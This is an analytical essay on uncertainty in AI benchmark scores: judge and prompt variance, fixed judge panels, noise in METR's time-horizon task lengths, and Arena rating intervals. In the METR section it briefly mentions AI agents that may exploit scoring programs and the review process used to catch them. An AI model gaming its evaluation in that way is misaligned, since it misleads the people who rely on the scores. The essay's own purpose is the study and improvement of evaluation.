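σ²_I/n + σ²_J/J + σ²_P/P + σ²_IJ/(nJ) + σ²_IP/(nP) + σ²_JP/(JP) + σ²_IJP/(nJP) + σ²_E/(nJPR)

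where I, J and P in the subscripts stand for items, judges and prompts, and E for the remaining noise. Kishore uses the components to work out how reliably a design ranks individual answers. For that purpose the item × judge interaction is the largest source of error. A benchmark average is different, because the interaction averages out over the items and the judges' average strictness doesn't.

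The usual item-sampling interval includes every term divided by n. It omits the three terms that contain only judges and prompts. In Kishore's example, the omitted components add up to 0.139 with one judge and one prompt. Here is what the formula gives for several designs:

| Items | Judges | Prompts | Runs | Standard error from the spread of item scores | Standard error including judges and prompts |
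|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 120 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 120 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Using a hundred times as many items reduces the full standard error only from 0.39 to 0.37, just as taking 10,000 readings does not remove the error in the calibration factor. Using three judges and four prompts reduces it to 0.22, but requires 12 grades per answer instead of one.

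An evaluator can estimate the components in a small pilot study before paying for a large one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared a $16 pilot on 30 items with a $75 study on 150 items, in which judges assessed the political ideology of texts. When the judges chose the more conservative of two texts, the pilot predicted the full study's variance to within 5.8%. When they rated single texts from 1 to 5, the pilot underestimated the variance by 25.5%. The pilot identified the largest component in both cases. Its data were a subset of the full study's, so a new data set would be a harder test.

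### Messing's safety, ideology and Arena results

Messing's safety study uses 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's responses are safe. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded every item with five prompt wordings at three temperatures, eight times each. The judge panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean. In the safety and ideology studies, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

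Messing discloses funding from MLCommons, the industry consortium that publishes AILuminate. The results don't apply directly to AILuminate's official grades, which come from a fixed set of specialised evaluator models.

Messing also checked coverage by treating each of the 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature as a separate evaluation, with the average over all 45 as the target. The usual 95% interval contained the target for 80% of the combinations in the safety study and 49% in the study with ideology ratings. The corrected interval contained it for 93% in both. If anything, this test overstates the coverage of both kinds of interval, because the target is an average over the same items. The intervals are widened to allow for error from the selection of items, but that error is absent from the test.

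The item × judge interaction was the largest component of variance in the safety verdicts. When Messing repeated the analysis on 24 of the items with stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the interaction accounted for 60.6% of the variance of a single verdict, up from 23.8% with the original judges on the same items. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for only 4.0%.

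These percentages can mislead someone who wants an interval for an average. With one judge and 1,000 items, the interaction's 60.6 units of variance add 60.6/1,000, or 0.06, to the variance of the mean. The 4.0 units from average strictness add the full 4.0, more than 60 times as much. The usual interval includes the interaction but omits the average strictness.

In a test on Chatbot Arena data, coverage of the usual 95% interval fell to 78% as Messing increased the number of matches to 2,000, while coverage of the corrected interval stayed at 95%. The drop was larger in a simulation with one judge, one prompt and one temperature, where coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Averaging over three prompts and including their variance kept coverage near 52%, and also doing this for three judges raised it to about 84%. Coverage reached 95% once the design also averaged over three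 temperatures. Messing enlarged the judge and temperature effects in the simulation to make each step visible, so its percentages are not estimates for a typical benchmark.

The ideology study also includes a case that no interval would fix. When the judges compared two texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first in 5% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the prompt and temperature, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average, 34%, was far from the results for Claude and Gemini. In a pilot, all three judges tended to choose the second text, and some of that bias remained after Messing balanced the order. Messing left this comparison out of the coverage results and recommends finding the fault in the scoring instead of widening the interval.

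### Can three judges show how much judges differ?

The corrected interval depends on an estimate of the variance between judges, and most of these studies have only three to five judges. Three averages leave two degrees of freedom, so the estimate is very uncertain. If the judges are a random sample and their averages follow a normal distribution, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation between judges:

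| Judges | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Correct multiplier for a 95% interval | Coverage with the usual 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 2.05 | 94% |

The last two columns apply when differences between judges are the main source of error. They use the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in an estimated standard deviation.

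Kishore's estimate of 0.077 for the variance between three judges has a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. That corresponds to a standard deviation between 0.14 and 2.0 points on the scale from 0 to 5, so variation between judges could hardly matter or could make the average nearly meaningless. Messing similarly finds that intervals contain the target only 80% to 90% of the time when a source of variation has about three levels. In Messing's simulations, a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model to measure how much the result varies, restored the intended coverage.

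Three judges can therefore show that judges differ, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. For the same reason, the 43.8% figure for the AILuminate panel describes its three judges reasonably well but is weak evidence about LLM judges in general.

Adding judges is harder than adding items because there are only a few families of strong models, and their training data overlap, so they may share mistakes. Ten versions of the same model would narrow the interval without adding much information about how other judges would grade. Prompts are easier to add because an evaluator can simply write more of them, and Kishore recommends six to ten. But if the prompts are near-identical paraphrases, the measured variance will understate how much wording matters. Messing had a language model write the alternative prompts, so he treats the measured prompt variance as a lower bound.

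### The Institute's model of individual graders

Instead of estimating a variance for judges in general, an evaluator can estimate how each particular judge differs from the others. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a method for this that they developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They use a generalized linear model, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of factors. The simplest version is

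φ = β₀ + β₁G

where G is +1 if an LLM judge gave the score and −1 if a person did. The difference between the two kinds of grader is therefore 2β₁. A link function converts φ into the probability of each possible score.

For pass/fail scores, φ can be the log-odds of a pass, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. Suppose the judge's log-odds are 0.5 lower than the human grader's. If the human grader passes 70% of a set of similar answers, the judge passes about 59%, and if the human grader passes 95%, the judge passes about 92%. Because the same log-odds difference can shift the score by different amounts, it would be wrong to subtract the same number of percentage points everywhere.

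The evaluator can then add a term for each tested model to estimate which is better after allowing for the grader. An interaction between grader and tested model shows whether a judge favours its own answers, and one between grader and item shows where graders disagree. A term for length shows whether a grader rewards longer responses. With several human and LLM graders, the statistical model estimates an overall difference between humans and LLMs and a separate deviation for each grader. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language summary, evaluators can assess their judge and answer their main research question in the same analysis.

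The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and updates it with the data to produce a probability distribution. An evaluator can also decide beforehand how large a difference between grader and human would still be negligible, then check whether the whole 95% credible interval lies within that limit.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data. In one example, a researcher and an LLM judge both score 100 answers from 1 to 10, and the statistical model correctly identifies the judge as stricter. The examples show how to use the method, but they don't test its coverage with real judges. With only three judges, the starting assumptions also strongly influence any estimate of how much judges vary in general. The method is better suited to measuring how one named judge differs from human graders, because every answer graded by both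 contributes to the estimate.

### The case for a score defined by its judge

Someone who reports a score from one judge can object that the choice of judge isn't an error at all. The argument has three premises:

1. A 95% interval should contain the target quantity in 95% of repetitions, so its width should reflect only what changes between repetitions.
2. An evaluator may define the target quantity as the average pass rate on questions of this kind under a named judge and prompt.
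3. Under that definition, the judge and prompt are the same in every repetition.

If all three hold, differences between judges do not belong in the interval. Another judge's score would be a measurement of something else.

In measurement science, many quantities are defined by the method used to measure them. Rockwell hardness depends on how far an indenter of a specified shape sinks into a metal under a specified load. To find a petrol's research octane number, a technician burns it in a standard test engine and compares its knocking with that of reference fuels. A petrol that knocks like a blend of 95% isooctane and 5% heptane is rated 95. The motor octane test uses the same kind of engine at a higher speed and with a hotter mixture, and typically rates such a petrol at about 85. Nobody includes the 10-point gap in the uncertainty of either number, because each test defines its own quantity.

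NIST's report AI 800-3 makes a similar choice explicit for benchmark questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which treats those questions as a sample from a larger set. NIST compared the two using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results were correct because they concerned different quantities. An evaluator can likewise treat judges as a fixed list or as a sample.

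Treating them as a sample also requires a population, which is hard to define. Messing treats the choice of model as fixed in the statistical analysis because there is "no meaningful population to sample from". Kishore accepts either treatment if the report states which one it uses. In the simulated example with four prompts and three judges, treating the judges as fixed raises the reliability coefficient for ranking answers from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to rankings by those three judges.

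### Why the corrected interval is too wide for a fixed panel

Messing's corrected variance includes a term for the spread between judges, although the analysis treats the judges as fixed. The term doesn't belong there if the goal is to estimate the average score these same judges would give, because their average strictness would be the same in every repetition and would add no variance. Including the term would make the 95% interval too wide, so the interval would contain the panel's average more than 95% of the time (over-coverage).

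Zhu and colleagues give a formula that covers both a full panel and a sample from it. If an evaluator draws K judges at random from a panel of K_tot, the judges' average strictness contributes

(σ²_J/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

to the variance of the score, where σ²_J is the variance of the judges' averages within the panel. For the Qwen answers on MT-Bench, σ²_J is 0.947. One randomly chosen judge contributes all of it, a standard deviation of 0.97 points. Three of the five judges contribute 0.158, or 0.40 points. All five contribute nothing, because there is no longer any choice of judge.

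With one response to each question, graded by all five judges, the standard error for this fixed panel is about 0.16 and the 95% interval is ±0.3 points. If the evaluator treats the judges as a sample from a large population, the standard error is about 0.51 and the interval is ±1.0 points, even with the usual multiplier of 1.96. The wider interval would practically always contain the fixed panel's average.

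Using every judge on every response costs five times as much as using one. Zhu and colleagues propose assigning the judges in rotation, so that each grades a fifth of the responses. A random judge for each question is another option. These are the standard errors for Qwen's score with 80 questions and one verdict on each, when the target is the panel's average:

| How the evaluator assigns judges | Standard error from the spread of item scores | True standard error |
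|---|---|---|
| One random judge for the whole test | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| A random judge for each question | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Judges in rotation | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Choosing a judge at random for each question makes the error from judge choice independent across questions rather than shared, so the usual confidence interval includes it. This requires no extra grading. Rotating through the judges is slightly more precise because each judge grades the same number of questions.

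Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked a different model first, out of five, than the full panel did. With five verdicts per question on MT-Bench, this happened in 51% of repetitions with a single judge and 20% with rotation. Qwen's answers tied for first place when Qwen was the judge and came last when Claude was, so the judges differed in how they treated particular models as well as in average strictness. A difference in average strictness alone would not change the ranking, since it affects all the models equally.

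Rotation recovers the panel's average, which isn't necessarily the right score. If all five judges are too lenient, the average is too high and every method in the table reproduces the error.

### Readers who want to know what is correct or safe

The argument for defining a score by its judge is sound if all three premises hold, but most readers will still take "94% safe" as a statement about safety, not about one judge's verdicts. An evaluator who treats the judge as fixed when calculating the interval has to use the same definition in the conclusion. They can't claim that one model is safer than another without evidence that the judge's verdicts track safety.

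Engineers use the octane number because they have evidence that it helps predict which fuels will make an engine knock, and they know roughly how that depends on the engine. A judge's pass rate needs similar evidence, usually from human grades.

Adding the variance between judges doesn't provide that support, because that variance measures disagreement, not error. In Kishore's simulation, all the LLM judges reward length more than human graders do, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The panel still agrees well with human graders by the usual measures, and the bias raises its reliability because the judges all give higher scores to the same long answers.

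Disagreement between judges can still help find mistakes. Messing compared three LLM judges with nine human raters on 50 texts about state institutions. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement with the human majority from 76.3% to 80.2%. The LLM verdicts always matched the human majority in the third of texts where the judges' verdicts varied least, but matched it 54.6% of the time in the third where they varied most. About a fifth of the averaged verdicts still disagreed with the human majority, and an interval based on differences between judges would not have corrected them.

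### Judges that change or disappear

The third premise requires the judge to stay the same. Anyone can reuse a grading prompt years later if the evaluator published it in full, but a judge that runs on a company's servers is harder to preserve. Kishore warns that companies update such models without notice, and they withdraw old versions. Messing found that MT-Bench's code refers to its GPT-4 judge by a general name that has pointed to different versions over time. Two scores produced with the same code may therefore come from different judges.

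Standards for hardness and octane numbers specify the equipment and procedure closely enough for many laboratories to build and check their own machines, so the standards don't depend on any one machine surviving. Laboratories use reference materials to keep their results consistent. The remaining differences between machines count as uncertainty, which laboratories estimate by comparing results on the same material. But other people can't build a copy of a hosted model from its name.

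Evaluators can strengthen the definition by using an open-weight judge and storing its exact version, settings and prompt. If the judge has to change, they can have the new one regrade stored responses and measure the shift directly. This works much better than predicting the shift from the variance among three other judges. If they kept no responses and can no longer use the old judge, that variance may be the only guide to how far the scores could differ.

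If a report says only that "an LLM judge" graded the answers, many different scores would fit the description. Measurement scientists call the spread that comes from an incomplete definition definitional uncertainty. Naming the judge, its version and the prompt removes most of this uncertainty without any new data.

### Which interval answers which question?

| Question | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
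| How would the model score on exactly these questions with this judge and prompt? | Rerun-only interval, including new verdicts from the judge |
| How would it score on similar questions with this judge and prompt? | Item-sampling interval |
| What would this fixed panel give on average on similar questions? | Item-sampling interval calculated from the panel's average for each item |
| What would comparable judges and prompts give on average on similar questions? | Interval that adds the judge and prompt components, with a larger multiplier if there are few judges |
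| What share of the answers to similar questions is correct or safe? | Interval from a correction based on human labels, such as PPI++ |

For Qwen's responses on MT-Bench, the answer to the second question is about 6.0 ± 0.4 if Claude is the named judge, and 7.1 ± 0.3 for the five-judge panel. Treating those five as a sample of comparable judges, with the multiplier of 2.78 from the earlier table, widens the panel's interval to 7.1 ± 1.4, which still excludes uncertainty from the choice of prompt. None of these intervals measures how good people would find the responses, because the calculation uses no human grades.

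## Benchmarks that end in a fit: time horizons and ratings

Of the AI scores that come from a further fit, METR's time horizon is most like the calibration example from physics, because its fit relies on earlier measurements of how long each task takes a human expert. METR knows those times only roughly.

### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon as a way to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. METR calculates it in three steps:

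1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher or expert estimates the length.
2. The AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones, and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

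The curve has two parameters, the horizon h and a slope β. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This gives a slope β of about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

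METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

These intervals are wide. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper ends are high because the suite has few tasks long enough for these models to fail, even though METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview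 in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR extended its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks could give the curve more data at its upper end, but they are also harder to time.

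### Independent errors in the human times

The bootstrap keeps each task's recorded length together with its results. Suppose the only person who finished a task was unusually fast, so its recorded length is too short. Some resamples contain this task twice and others omit it, so its error shifts the refitted horizon from one resample to the next. The interval therefore already includes the scatter from errors that arise separately for each task. Because the bootstrap resamples whole families, the interval also includes the scatter from errors shared within a family.

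In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human times to the horizons and got intervals 14% wider, which corresponds to about 30% more variance. Some of the increase may be double counting, which JCGM warns against, because the recorded times that the bootstrap resamples already contain this noise.

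The same reasoning applies to scoring the AI's attempts. If a faulty program fails correct solutions to one task, the bootstrap treats that as part of the variation between tasks. A flawed scoring policy that affects many families produces a shared error. For example, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may have exploited the scoring program, and people then decide which results to change. If those reviewers are consistently too strict or too lenient, every resample contains the same mistake.

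### Testers who are all too slow

Suppose the human testers were poorly motivated and took 1.5 times as long on every task as motivated professionals would have taken. The recorded lengths are all 1.5 times too long, and the fitted horizon is too:

(1.5t)/(1.5h) = t/h

If slow testers make every task time 1.5 times too long, the predicted chance of success on each task stays the same, and the curve fits as well as before. But a true horizon of 8 hours is estimated as 12, and both ends of the interval are also 1.5 times too high. The bootstrap cannot include this error because every resample uses times from the same slow testers.

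METR thinks its recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the testers know less about each task's background than someone who does similar work daily. It also notes that top engineers would be faster. Other choices would make the recorded times longer. METR ignores failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but if someone gives up after three hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than three hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%.

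Some of these differences are matters of definition. A horizon measured against contractors who are new to the code is a different quantity from one measured against employees who know it well, just as scores from two judges can be different quantities. Poor motivation, however, is a source of error if the horizon is meant to describe motivated professionals.

A shared error could be large compared with the 14% widening. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would barely affect the rate of progress, though, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In all the variations tested, doubling times changed by less than 10%.

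An error that grows with task length could change the trend. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and METR reports that its researcher Tom Cunningham warned that consistently wrong estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The same could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did without more data.

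### How noisy task lengths shift the horizon

Even independent errors in the human times can shift the horizon. Some tasks have a long recorded time only because the tester was slow or an expert guessed too high, so the tasks with the longest recorded times are, on average, shorter than recorded. An AI agent completes them more often than it would complete tasks that were truly that long, so its horizon comes out too high.

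To calculate the shift, measure lengths in doublings, so that a 4-hour task is one doubling longer than a 2-hour task. Let the true lengths have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the errors in the recorded lengths have standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed and independent of each other, the tasks recorded at length x have an average true length of

μ + λ(x − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

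If τ is 3 doublings and σ is 1, λ is 9/10, so tasks recorded as 10 doublings above the mean are actually 9 above it on average.

The AI agent succeeds half the time on tasks whose average true length equals its true horizon. If that horizon is H doublings above the mean, the recorded length of these tasks is H/λ doublings above it. With H = 6 and λ = 0.9, the recorded length is 6.67 doublings above the mean, which is 0.67 too many. The fit therefore overstates the horizon by a factor of 2^0.67, or about 1.6.

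| True horizon, doublings from the mean task | Fitted horizon, doublings from the mean task | Fitted horizon divided by true horizon |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.44 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| +2 | +2.22 | 1.17 |
| +4 | +4.44 | 1.36 |
| +6 | +6.67 | 1.59 |

If the mean task took 11 minutes, a model with a true horizon six doublings higher, or about 12 hours, would get a fitted horizon of 19 hours. The noise also makes the trend look steeper, because it lowers the fitted horizons of weak models and raises those of strong ones. A true doubling time of 5 months would look like 4.5 months. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

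An error of one doubling is realistic. METR estimates that 80% of individual testers' times are within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 and 1.5 doublings, and averaging several testers' times reduces the first figure.

The other assumptions are less secure. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours and need not follow a normal distribution. The calculation also assumes classical error, which is independent of the true length. A researcher who knows little about a task might instead guess a typical length for tasks of that kind. The guesses would then vary less than the true lengths, which would scatter evenly around each guess. This is called Berkson error, and it would not shift the 50% horizon but would still make the curve too shallow. Nguyen and Fithian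 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks use an expert's value, so the real data may contain both kinds of error.

METR estimated the shift with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the task lengths in 200 simulated data sets at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve, and measured how the horizon changed. It then extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the noise would have raised the horizon by a factor of 1.57. That is close to the example, but the agreement may be a coincidence. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. Unlike the formula, SIMEX showed little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

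The adjusted figure is still inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured in doublings, the shift is about 0.65, and the lower end of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.6. If the scatter is roughly normal, a shift of that size would reduce coverage from 95% to about 80%. Four times as many tasks of the same kind would halve the standard error and reduce coverage to about 40%.

### The sources of uncertainty in METR's note

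METR's March 2026 note gives a size for most of the main sources of uncertainty. The last column here follows from how the bootstrap works:

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Included in the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Partly, as an effect of task choice |
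| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, with a plausible range of 0–60% | Scatter yes, shift no |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear | No |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty and is least certain about noise in the task lengths. It says its model omits this noise. The fit does treat the lengths as exact, but resampling the tasks still picks up the scatter that the noise causes.

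Because of the curve's shape, better results can lower the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, on which a steep logistic curve would predict almost certain success. A shallower curve fits those failures better, but it also raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A few longer tasks can also strongly affect the estimated horizon. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model passed no attempts on tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

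Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the recent 50% horizons, but the corrections overlap, so adding their percentages would overstate the combined effect. Fitting a curve with the same slope for every model lowers Opus 4.6's horizon, and adjusting for noise then lowers it by only another 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Four versions of the curve gave noise-adjusted horizons between about 6.8 and 7.9 hours. METR also found a mistake in its fitting method in March, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

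### Forecasts that treat human times as known

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a Bayesian model to the same data, with a separate difficulty for each task. Moss warns that all the resulting intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as known. The public data give only the average of the successful times for each task, so they don't show how much the testers' times varied.

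Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The choice of growth curve matters more for long forecasts. If growth is exponential, the 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. A curve with accelerating growth fits the existing data equally well and gives an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

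Moss also estimated how often a model succeeds on a randomly chosen task of a given length. By this definition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes from METR. Moss's model uses a single spread for how far difficulty departs from what task length predicts, so errors in guessed human times count as real variation in difficulty. In the replies, a statistician who works with METR suggested this as one reason the horizons were so short. The statistician treated guessed and measured times separately and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician also counted measured human times for only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

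### Ratings from pairwise votes

Arena's ratings also come from a fit, but the votes themselves are the data. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a strength r, and the chance that model i beats model j is

1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The fit finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Leaderboards often convert them to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. The original Elo system updates ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result, but a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together, and their order doesn't matter.

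A simple bootstrap for these ratings resamples the votes and refits the model. For two equally good models with n direct votes between them, the standard error of the rating gap is about 347/√n points. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval is about ±6.8 points. This interval includes random variation in who voted, what they asked and which answer they chose. It can be too narrow if a few people cast many votes each, because resampling single votes treats votes from the same person as independent. It also applies only to the kind of people who vote on the site.

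### An LLM judge instead of voters

Voters have different preferences, but these differences mostly average out if each voter casts only a few votes, much as they would if a judge were chosen at random for each question. When one LLM judge decides every comparison, its biases cause errors that are shared across all of them.

Suppose the judge multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.1, perhaps because the model comes from the same family. This raises the model's rating by 16.6 points (400 × log₁₀(1.1)) in every resample. With 10,000 verdicts on different prompts, the interval of ±6.8 points would almost never contain the true gap.

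Random mistakes by the judge shrink rating gaps, just as they shrink gaps in accuracy. If the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 79 points.

As with benchmark items, repeated verdicts on one prompt are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. If a judge gives 20 identical verdicts on each of 500 prompts, resampling prompts gives the correct interval of about ±30 points, while resampling the 10,000 verdicts separately gives ±6.8.

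### Removing a few votes

Suppose model A leads model B by 5,098 votes to 4,902. The difference of 196 votes is 1.96 standard errors, so the lead is just statistically significant. Removing 197 of A's wins, or about 2% of the votes, would put B ahead. In general, with n votes, removing a fraction of about 1.96/√n, all of them wins for the leader, erases a lead that is just significant. With a million votes, that is about 0.2%.

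Removing a random 2% of the votes would hardly change the result. The bootstrap measures how much the ratings vary when votes change at random, so its interval does not describe the effect of removing selected votes.

When the two leading models are closer, even fewer votes can change their order. Jenny Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's influence on a model's rating is roughly proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning. Removing B's loss to a model it should beat 90% of the time therefore raises B's rating about 1.8 times as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

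### Can a test of fit find these errors?

A time-horizon curve can fail a test of fit, unlike a plain benchmark average, which always passes a chi-squared test. The curve has only two parameters for 228 tasks, and the observed success rates may not follow its shape. An exact chi-squared test is difficult because the curve is nonlinear and repeated attempts at a task depend on each other, but an evaluator can still compare the curve's predictions with the results.

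Nguyen and Fithian did this by replacing METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their more flexible curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline on all 12 measures. It substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the different curves were nearly the same.

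They also checked whether repeated attempts at the same task were independent. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty. METR's bootstrap already allows for this by resampling tasks and families.

Testing the fit cannot detect that all the testers were 1.5 times too slow, because that error leaves every predicted probability unchanged. It is also unlikely to detect the shift caused by noisy task lengths, because the noise makes the curve shallower and a shallower logistic curve still fits the results well. Finding these errors requires other evidence, such as times from several people on the same task or from a group recruited differently.

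For ratings, a test of fit can check whether the results of different pairings agree. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should win about 76% of its votes against C. A result of 60%, with enough votes, would show that one strength per model is not enough. A judge that favours certain models can still pass this test. If it adds a constant bᵢ to each model's strength, the predicted chance of winning depends on

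(rᵢ + bᵢ) − (rⱼ + bⱼ)

The fit then estimates r + b for each model, and the votes contain no information about how much of that sum is bias. An evaluator can measure the bias by collecting human votes on the same pairs of answers and comparing the two sets of ratings.

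## What published AI evaluations put in their intervals

Published AI evaluations rarely include measured judge error in their confidence intervals. Many give no interval at all, or give one that omits the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three studies that used language models to label texts. None of the benchmarks broke down the variance due to prompt wording, temperature or interactions such as the one between items and judges. The paper describes what several well-known evaluations publish:

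| Evaluation | What it tests | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software issues | None |
| Tau-bench | Customer-service agents | None |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | Reruns of the same tasks |
| PaperBench | Reproducing AI research papers | Reruns of the same tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Reruns of the same tasks |
| Vals.ai | Various professional tasks | Reruns of the same tasks |
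| AlpacaEval | Following instructions | Choice of items |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two answers | Choice of votes |

A missing interval is the easiest fault to repair. For pass/fail scores, a reader can calculate one from the score and the number of items. If an interval omits uncertainty from the choice of items, the evaluator can add it without new data, using the existing result for each item. To include grading error shared across items, the evaluator has to collect human grades or other independent evidence of the judge's accuracy.

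Rerunning the grading does not reveal mistakes that the judge repeats. Version 1.0 of AILuminate combined several judge models. Since version 1.2, it has used a single deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained, so regrading would show no variation.

### Unlabelled error bars

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI labs usually draw error bars of one standard error either side of the score, often without labeling them. Such a bar contains the target quantity only about 68% of the time.

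If the one-standard-error bars of two models just touch, and the scores are independent with equal standard errors, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of each score, so the gap is only 1.41 of its own standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If two 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

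Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". As Arawjo points out, readers can't tell from this label whether the bars show a standard error or an interval. Taken literally, it describes resampling the attempts at each problem, which would leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. METR's report on time horizons was the only one Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars.

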